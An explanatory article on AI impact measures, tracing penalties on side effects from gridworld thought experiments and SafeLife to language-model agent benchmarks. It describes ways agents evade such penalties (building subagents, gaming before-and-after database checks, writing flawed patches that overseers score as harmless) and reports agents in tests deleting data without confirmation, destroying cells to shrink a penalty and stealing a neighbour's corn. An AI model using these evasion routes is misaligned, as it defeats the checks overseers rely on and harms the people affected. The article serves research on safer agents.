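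Armstrong and Levinstein worried about a related case, in which many low-impact AIs make separate decisions that add up to a large effect. They propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, so that it plans as though the others were off. Alice and Bob, the AIs that aim the laser, ignore each other in the same way. This works for the two AIs with the cancer task, because if each assumes that the other is off, its baseline contains no cure and its R returns to 60.

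Indifference does much less to limit effects that accumulate. Suppose each of a hundred AIs takes 1% of a river's water. If each plans as though the others were off, it expects to leave the river 99% full, and together they drain it. An AI that took account of the others might at least notice that its 1% was the last of the water. Likewise, the laser scheme succeeds because neither AI counts the combined effect of the two coordinates. Armstrong and Levinstein call their remedy a patch. They warn that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of any more reasons it is unsafe, even though it may still be unsafe.

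### A robot that builds a robot

In February 2020 Armstrong wrote a series of posts about subagents, then combined them into one, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The clearest example is in an earlier post of the series, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. A robot earns 1 point when it reaches a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. There are teleporters along one wall, and a robot that touches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which counts as becoming very powerful in this small world.

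To prevent it, the designers penalise changes in attainable utility, which measures how well the robot could pursue other goals. The only other goal here is to stand on a red button, which the robot can reach only by teleporting. If the nearest teleporter is k moves away, the robot needs k moves and one teleport to reach the button, so its attainable utility is γᵏ⁺¹.

The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 (an invented figure), its attainable utility is 0.73. A step closer would raise this to 0.81, a step away would lower it to 0.66, and either would incur a penalty. So far, the penalty works as intended if its coefficient is large enough. The robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, and reaches the blue button without ever gaining the power to teleport.

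Now suppose the robot can build a subagent from nearby parts. While it builds, it stays two moves from a teleporter, and its quickest way to the red button is still to go there itself. Its attainable utility does not change, so there is no penalty. The robot programs the subagent to wait until the robot is clearly not heading for the red button, and then pursue the blue one. Then it switches the subagent on and stands still.

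The subagent walks to a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. If only the robot's own presence there counts, the subagent can carry the robot. If building takes five turns, waiting one, and the trip three, the point is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.39, compared with 0.01 if the robot needs 40 turns to walk. The subagent can now go anywhere, but the robot is still three turns from the red button, as it was at the start.

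### Penalties on an agent and penalties on the world

Armstrong calls a penalty indexical if it refers to a particular agent's abilities. Attainable utility and relative reachability are indexical, because they depend on what the agent could achieve or reach. The weighted-variable distance is non-indexical, because it refers only to the state of the world.

The difference shows up in the mathematics. Let v(s, π, ρ) be the expected reward for an auxiliary goal if, from state s, the agent follows policy π and the subagent follows policy ρ. The agent has programmed the subagent to respond to π with the policy σ(π). The agent's own ability and the ability of the pair are then:

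V_agent(s) = max_π v(s, π, σ(π))

V_pair(s) = max_π,ρ v(s, π, ρ)

V_pair is at least as large as V_agent because the pair could always choose σ, the subagent's programmed response. Designers want to limit V_pair, but an indexical penalty uses V_agent, which depends on the σ the agent chooses. In the corridor, V_agent stays at 0.73, while V_pair is 0.81 if a subagent that can teleport needs two turns to fetch the robot and take it to the red button.

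With the inaction baseline, whether a subagent evades the penalty depends on whether the penalty counts losses or gains in V. Because V_pair is never below V_agent, the pair's loss is never greater than the agent's, so a penalty that keeps the agent's loss small also keeps the pair's loss small. Relative reachability in its usual form counts only losses, so a subagent does not evade it. Attainable utility also counts gains, and a subagent mostly evades that part of the penalty, because the pair's gain can be enormous while the agent's is zero.

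In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong notes that whether a measure counts gains or losses matters, rather than whether it uses goals or states. Designers could therefore protect the attainable utility measure by counting only losses, but it would then ignore gains in power, including those from disabling an off-switch. Relative reachability has the same limitation. Under either measure, an agent could gain power without needing a subagent to avoid a penalty.

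The weighted-variable distance contains only differences in the listed variables, with no V. If the subagent raises the price of a loaf by ten pence, R increases by as much as if the agent had done it. The inaction baseline does not depend on the agent's choices, so the agent cannot bring it closer to the actual world by standing still while the subagent works.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which skips only the latest action, does depend on those choices. Let s_t be the actual state and s′_t the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last step. If the agent did in fact do nothing, then in a world without chance

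s_t = s′_t, so d(s_t, s′_t) = 0

for every deviation measure d. As *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out, this includes the long list of variables. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing for ever and incurs no further penalty.

| Deviation measure | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted-variable distance | Not evaded | Evaded |
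| Relative reachability (losses only) | Not evaded | Evaded |
| Attainable utility (gains and losses) | Mostly evaded | Evaded |

### Whether rollouts catch the subagent

Krakovna objected that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, whether or not there is a subagent. An inaction rollout should include whatever the subagent later does. In the corridor, the rollout showed no effect only because the subagent never put the robot on the red button. Designers could add auxiliary goals that any subagent would achieve, such as reaching any state other than the starting one.

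Armstrong replied that this required a general definition of a subagent, which he thought nobody would find. Krakovna answered that designers only had to recognise the starting state, and she seems right about that. Armstrong's other reply is harder to answer. The penalty for building a subagent must exceed the penalty for doing the task without one, and a subagent can control the auxiliary rewards very finely.

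Krakovna agreed that a subagent could benefit an agent driving on a winding road. With inaction rollouts, the agent can incur a penalty every time it turns the wheel, because doing nothing would lead to a crash. If a subagent drives instead, the agent does nothing and stops incurring these penalties. In effect, this replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent does.

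Rollouts that follow some other policy π₀ can be worse. Armstrong's subagent must preserve the agent's abilities if the agent follows π₀, but may otherwise do as it likes. The subagent therefore behaves well in every simulation, but the real agent stands still, which frees the real subagent from its restrictions. This trick fails if the rollout uses inaction or the agent's actual policy, because the subagent then cannot tell simulation from reality.

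### How free the subagent is

With attainable utility and the inaction baseline, the subagent still has some limits. If it were about to achieve an auxiliary goal, the agent could achieve that goal best by waiting, so V_agent and the penalty would rise. The subagent can therefore gain the ability to achieve the goal, which the agent would be penalised for gaining, as long as it doesn't achieve it. Armstrong concluded that attainable utility roughly turns into the long list of variables. Turner disagreed, arguing that auxiliary rewards based on the pixels of a camera image look nothing like such a list. If he is right, the subagent may be freer than Armstrong suggested, because designers choose the list to reveal a takeover and don't choose random rewards for that purpose.

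If the penalty counts losses of ability, the agent must avoid those too. The subagent could promise to take the agent to the red button in the original number of turns if the agent ever asked. The agent never asks, but the promise keeps its attainable utility constant, even if the subagent has taken the agent apart. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but having a bank card. With many auxiliary goals, the subagent would need many such arrangements. Armstrong expects a highly intelligent agent to find them, and they only have to bring the penalty below that of the other useful plans, not to zero.

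Including the subagent's abilities in the penalty would solve the problem if designers could define a subagent. Armstrong's subagent can be a brainless machine that only moves straight ahead, and he points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor would work as well. A boulder makes no choices, so it makes no sense to ask how much reward it could collect by choosing differently. Designers could instead drop the comparison with inaction and penalise high attainable utility whoever causes it. A commenter warned that an agent with this penalty would try to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, because the penalty could not distinguish people from subagents.

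### What the list of variables still permits

The weighted-variable distance has a narrow advantage here, but it does not stop an agent from building a subagent. A machine capable of taking over a country can sit idle in a basement without changing share prices or the death rate, so R stays near zero until the machine acts.

When the subagent does act, it can help hold the variables in place. In the earlier cancer example, publishing the cure gave R = 60, while publishing it and controlling people gave R = 25. R is 25 whether the agent controls people itself or a thousand subagents do it. Subagents may make the plan easier, since many machines can watch more hospitals and stock exchanges than one. They can also keep correcting the variables after someone switches the agent off, which would be useful to an agent whose penalty covers later years.

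Removing agents' abilities from the formula does not help in the case of the two AIs with the same task either, because each still compares the world with a baseline in which the other produces the cure.

### Turner's attempts to close the gap

Turner accepted the corridor example. He described the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power as the main open problem in impact measurement, but thought that it came from a design choice that researchers could correct. Later that month he proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task:

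Penalty(s, a) = λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

Here Q is calculated as before, but for the agent's own task instead of an auxiliary goal. Turner reasoned that agents seek power to do better at their own goals. A subagent can help the agent reach a blue button while holding its ability to reach a red one constant, but it cannot improve the agent's ability at the task while also holding that ability constant.

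He then revised the formula so that the agent would not be penalised for immediate reward or for becoming less able to do the task. He also changed the divisor to the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for a step. In a small off-switch world with no subagent, an agent using the final version resisted being switched off only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas one using the earlier version had resisted at any λ up to 1.

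Armstrong found a way around the new penalty, an idea Turner credits originally to a commenter called Ofer. The agent programs the subagent to act differently depending on when the subagent is finished. If the agent finishes it on time, the subagent restrains the agent for one turn and then pursues the task. If the agent pauses for a turn, the subagent starts on the task as soon as it is ready. If the task takes equally long in both cases, the reward arrives at the same time whether the agent works or pauses now, so Q(s, a) = Q(s, ∅) and the penalty is zero. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and the penalty stays at zero.

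Armstrong traced all these cases to the agent's power to restrict its own future actions, which lets it redefine what "the best it could do" means. Turner largely agreed and wondered whether some design would remove the agent's incentive to do this. The problem had survived all his revisions, and he conceded that this was evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was hard to solve.

The change also removed a protection that the older version had offered. Krakovna imagined an AI that earns reward for designing new viruses. If a virus escaped and caused a pandemic without making the AI better at designing viruses, the AI would not be penalised for the pandemic, but it would be penalised for reading biology textbooks. Shah doubted that an agent could pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner compared this to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month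 without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether repairing a broken machine or making the staff work longer hours would count as an increase, and Turner left the question for later work. In 2023 Naiff and Goel, who cite Armstrong's subagent post, still regarded even the definition of low impact as unsettled.

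## 2019–2026: from small grids to language-model agents

The early gridworld experiments relied on a perfect simulator and on worlds small enough for a program to list every state. In a larger world, designers have to estimate the baseline and decide which variables to compare, and the calculation soon becomes too large to run. For relative reachability, a world with a billion states has about 10¹⁸ pairs of states to compare.

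### SafeLife

A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post suggested testing impact measures in Conway's Game of Life. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test of side effects based on the same game. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three living neighbours. The agent walks around the board and can create or remove living cells next to it. It earns three points for each living cell it adds to a marked blue area and one point for each red cell it removes.

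The board also contains green patterns that have no effect on the reward. Many are fragile, so a careless agent destroys them on its way to the blue and red cells. Some levels include spawners, which create yellow cells at random.

Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the agent's board with a copy in which the agent does nothing for as long as the real agent played. They let both boards run for another 1,000 steps, because random events can make a single final board unrepresentative, and calculate how often each square holds each type of cell. They measure the earth-mover distance between the two averages, the least work needed to turn one pattern into the other. Moving a cell n squares counts as tanh(n/5) units of work, or 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1.

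This is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing forecasts instead of single outcomes. A patch of yellow cells that grows back in a different shape hardly changes the average. But two undisturbed runs still differ by about 10% of the number of random cells.

The baseline is inaction, and the variables are the contents of the squares. The published safety score gives green cells a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. Wainwright and Eckersley could choose these weights because they had designed the levels and knew which patterns were fragile. They insisted that nobody should train agents on the score, since an agent that learned to protect green cells would not have learned to avoid side effects in general.

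Agents without a penalty became competent within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as they learned to focus on their goals, but did not fall further as they became more efficient.

Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a fixed penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. The agent got the amount back if it restored the cell. This is a weighted-variable distance with equal weights and a starting-state baseline. On boards without spawners, a moderate penalty gave the best balance between safety and performance, although safety was still poor. With a larger penalty, the agents tended to do nothing.

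On boards with spawners, the penalty grew whatever the agent did, but the agent could reduce it by destroying newly created yellow cells. It did so, and disrupted the yellow patterns more than an agent with no penalty. In levels where the only task was to reach the exit, even a mild penalty almost completely stopped agents from finding it and made them no safer.

SafeLife therefore used one measure of change to score agents and another to train them, and only the training measure caused damage. Wainwright and Eckersley calculated the earth-mover score after the agent had finished and did not use it for training. The starting-state penalty led agents to destroy yellow cells because training rewarded them for keeping the penalty small. The drastic plans that Yudkowsky and Armstrong described also require an agent that is trying to reduce a measure, so a measure used only to inspect the results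 gives the agent no motive to pursue them.

### Attainable utility from one learned number

In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested their method, attainable utility preservation, in SafeLife. The method penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals, and it needed neither a simulator nor a list of variables.

The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded images of what it saw. The researchers used these images to train an encoder, a neural network that compressed each image into a single number. This number was the reward for the only auxiliary goal. Over the next million steps, a second network learned to predict how much of this reward the agent could collect after each possible action, including doing nothing. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent was penalised according to the difference between the predictions for its chosen action and for doing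 nothing, while the penalty coefficient rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

Turner and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no penalty and one penalised for the distance between the current board and the starting board. For each of four tasks, they generated four sets of eight boards and trained agents on each set with five random seeds. The percentages in the table are relative to the agent with no penalty.

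| Task | Side effects with attainable utility | Reward with attainable utility | Result with the distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add cells, easy | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward than attainable utility |
| Remove cells, easy | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Add cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than attainable utility, but less reward |
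| Add cells near spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The distance penalty protected green cells better than attainable utility did in two of the three tasks without spawners. On those boards nothing moves unless the agent disturbs it, so the agent nearly always causes any difference from the starting board. With spawners, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. The plain distance can work in a world that otherwise stays still, though the agent does somewhat worse at its task.

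Attainable utility was the only method that did reasonably well in all four tasks, but the agents were tested on the same boards they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when they trained on more boards. Raising the final coefficient from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and above 0.5 it stopped moving entirely. With a random formula in place of the encoder, side effects fell by 48% near spawners but only slightly in the other tasks.

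Turner and colleagues were surprised that a single auxiliary goal was enough. They suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. Adding more goals had made agents safer in the small gridworlds but did not reliably do so in SafeLife, and they could not explain why. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which also used SafeLife, still describes defining a side-effect metric for many different settings as a major difficulty.

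### Comparing a database before and after

A language-model agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for instance by editing files or sending email. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, observe that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of such agents by evaluating them, not by training them with a penalty. One of their examples is AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark that runs an agent's code on nine simulated applications. Its tests check the final state of the database to see whether the agent completed the task and whether it made changes it should not have made.

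This kind of check is a simple impact measure. In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment from Tuesday to Friday, and the test compares three parts of the database.

| Variable | Before | After | May it change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the dentist's appointment | Tuesday | Friday | Yes | Pass |
| Number of other appointments | 14 | 13 | No | Fail |
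| Number of contacts | 212 | 212 | No | Pass |

In a benchmark, the variables are database records, and the baseline is the database before the task. Permitted changes have a weight of zero, and any other change has a weight so large that the agent fails, however well it did the task. Zhang and colleagues similarly divided the features of a household robot's world into free and locked. The benchmark's author decides which changes are permitted for each task.

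A starting-state baseline works here for the same reason it worked on SafeLife's still boards. If nobody else uses the simulated calendar, the agent must have made every change. In a real office, colleagues would move meetings and new messages would arrive while the agent worked, so the test would need to exclude those changes.

The comparison also detects only what the database contains. Kovalenko and Redchych classify sending an email as irreversible because people will have read it, even though it adds only one message to the mailbox. Comparing only the final state can miss temporary changes too. If an agent made a private file public for ten minutes and then restored the setting, the database would show no change, although strangers might have copied the file.

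EffectWorld, Kovalenko and Redchych's own benchmark, therefore checks each step. Every tool has a declaration of its effects, including whether it only reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. It also lists the records the tool reads and writes, and whether using the tool twice would duplicate the result. A program then replays the agent's actions to check that the agent got the user's confirmation before doing anything irreversible, did not repeat an action that would create a duplicate, and read each record before changing it.

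This is much easier to set up because it replaces a long list of weights with a few categories. However, the categories do not distinguish a trivial irreversible act from a disastrous one, and they protect only what the tools' developers thought to declare.

Agents still fail often in these tests. In one set of EffectWorld tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B deleted something or sent a message without confirmation 94 times. Kovalenko and Redchych also cite ClawsBench, a 2026 benchmark with simulated mail, calendar and document services, in which agents took unsafe actions in 7–33% of runs even with full supporting software.

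Kovalenko and Redchych then trained small models on examples that had passed their checks. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar task types and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with unfamiliar tools. The models' training to avoid unsafe actions carried over only partly to the new tools. The models had not seen the declarations, so they had learned to ask for confirmation before using particular tools rather than before any irreversible action.

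A model trained to copy good examples has less incentive to take drastic actions than one rewarded for a low score, because its training does not reward finding new ways to lower the score. An agent rewarded for passing a before-and-after check could learn to delete a record and restore it before the final check, or to make its changes in places the check does not cover.

### A penalty that changes during use

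*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* does use a penalty to steer language-model agents. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U for how useful it would be. One of them is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or making a minimal change. A group of overseers, which can be weaker language models, then scores every proposal. The penalty for action a in situation s is

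Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is the default. The system picks the action with the highest U − λΔ. This has the same form as attainable utility preservation, but a score can come from any source that produces a number. Nobody has to calculate how well the agent could pursue an auxiliary goal, which would be impractical for a language model at work on a large program.

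Designers also no longer have to find the right λ in advance. They choose a target α for how often they will tolerate harm, and the system adjusts λ after every action:

λ(next) = λ(now) + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a harmful action, 0 for a harmless one, and in between for partial harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to offset the increase from one harmful action, so λ stays level when one action in 20 is harmful.

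The researchers prove a limit on the average loss over the first T actions:

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

λ₀ is the starting coefficient, and λ* is a value high enough that the system always chooses the default. The proof adds up all the adjustments to λ. Each harmful action pushes λ up, but once λ reaches λ* the system chooses only the harmless default and λ falls again. It can therefore never rise far enough for harm to exceed the target by much. If λ* is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the limit is 3.7 percentage points above the target after 300 actions and 0.4 points above it after 3,000.

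The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The default must always be available and harmless, unlike inaction for a car on a highway.
- At least one overseer must score every other proposal differently from the default. If all the overseers give a harmful action exactly the default's scores, its penalty is zero and no λ will stop it.
- The system must find out whether each action was harmful. A limited delay or random errors in this feedback weaken the limit only slightly, but a consistent bias can keep the real rate of harm above the target indefinitely.

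The main test used 300 real software problems. A strong coding model proposed three patches for each, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten separate calls to a weaker model, each given only a small part of the program, scored the patches. The default was the patch the coding model had spent the least effort on.

| Setting | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
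|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, but with a target of 5% it solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than the default, when a gain of 17 points was possible. The proof guarantees a limit on harm but does not guarantee usefulness, and a system that always chose the default would also stay within that limit.

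Reward fell less in a test with text-based adventure games, where the loss counted avoidable ethical violations. In one game, a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the reward. In another, a target of 10% reduced them from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

The researchers also compared the adjustable coefficient with a fixed one. An agent crossed a grid where it could harm animals that were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both methods caused harm on about 22–23% of steps, but the adjustable coefficient earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed one earned 62. In a winter example, the agent with the fixed coefficient waited up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while the agent with the adjustable coefficient visited 36. The extra movement increased harm from 19 units to 55, which the researchers considered a reasonable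 trade because each square held fewer animals.

An adjustable coefficient solves only part of the problem of choosing μ. The coefficient, λ, falls a little after every harmless action until a harmful one gets through. This is tolerable when the harm is a flawed patch that someone can fix, but when the harm is a catastrophe, it carries the same danger that Armstrong and Levinstein saw in lowering μ until the AI acts. The researchers accept that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

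Because this penalty influences the agent's choices, it could also encourage drastic ways to reduce the penalty, though the design prevents some of them. The penalty compares each action with a default available at that moment, so the agent gains nothing by returning the world to an earlier state. The coding agent also offered only three patches, which left little room for an elaborate plan. Deceiving the overseers is a more likely way to reduce the penalty. If developers trained an agent to get a low penalty, it could learn to write harmful patches that the overseers score like the default. The penalty would also miss a delayed effect unless an overseer foresaw it.

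*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tested commercial models but does not report that any leading AI developer uses its method or another impact penalty. Kovalenko and Redchych's review of related work describes benchmarks, training methods and software that blocks risky actions, but mentions no such developer either. Neither paper surveys industry practice, so they do not show whether developers use impact penalties internally.

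### What agents will pay to avoid harm

A language model may already give some weight to a side effect that nobody has penalised. One way to estimate that weight is to make the model give something up to avoid the side effect. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) had nine language models each drive two tractors on a simulated farm, with the goal of bringing in as much corn as possible. When an animal blocked the route, the autopilot stopped and the model could drive over the animal, swerve around it, or take a much longer route. Driving over it used no extra fuel. Swerving usually used 2 extra units but sometimes none, and no tractor ever ran out of fuel.

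Rocks served as a control, because hitting one damaged the tractor and used up 10 units of fuel. Every model avoided at least 99% of them, so the models could operate the tractor and account for fuel use.

Each model played 30 shifts with instructions that listed morality among the things the team would be scored on but did not define it. It then played the same shifts with instructions that did not mention morality. The table shows how often each model drove over an animal when one was in the way.

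| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable result |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra killed the fewest animals and also harvested the most of its own corn, so sparing the animals did not require giving up the harvest. When morality was not mentioned, most models would not use even 2 units of spare fuel to avoid killing animals.

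Some models spared fewer animals when swerving used more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over about 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8. GPT-5.6 Terra spared more than 95% even when swerving used the most fuel. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues think this is partly because farm animals are worth money to the farmer, although the models did not give that reason. Some of the wild animals might also count as pests.

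These weights changed easily with the wording of the instructions. The published instructions included four points about driving the tractor, none of which mentioned animals. Removing them cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 17.8% to about 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 38.7% to about 4%. Adding text of the same length about things like the weather did not bring Gemini's rate back up, so the length of the instructions was not the cause. Turning off Claude Haiku 4.5's step-by-step reasoning raised its rate from 4.5% to 94.3%, even when the instructions mentioned morality.

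When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that the treatment of animals was part of the score, each drove over fewer than 1% of the animals. So a side effect is fairly easy to prevent if someone thinks to list it, at least in this game.

The models could also take corn from a neighbour's field, a side effect that the game never pointed out, and all of them did. Mentioning morality had no significant effect on this theft, although it cut the killing of animals by more than 80 percentage points in five of the six models with valid reasoning runs under both sets of instructions. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because the game stopped the tractor and prompted the models for a decision about each animal, but never prompted them to consider whether stealing the corn was acceptable.
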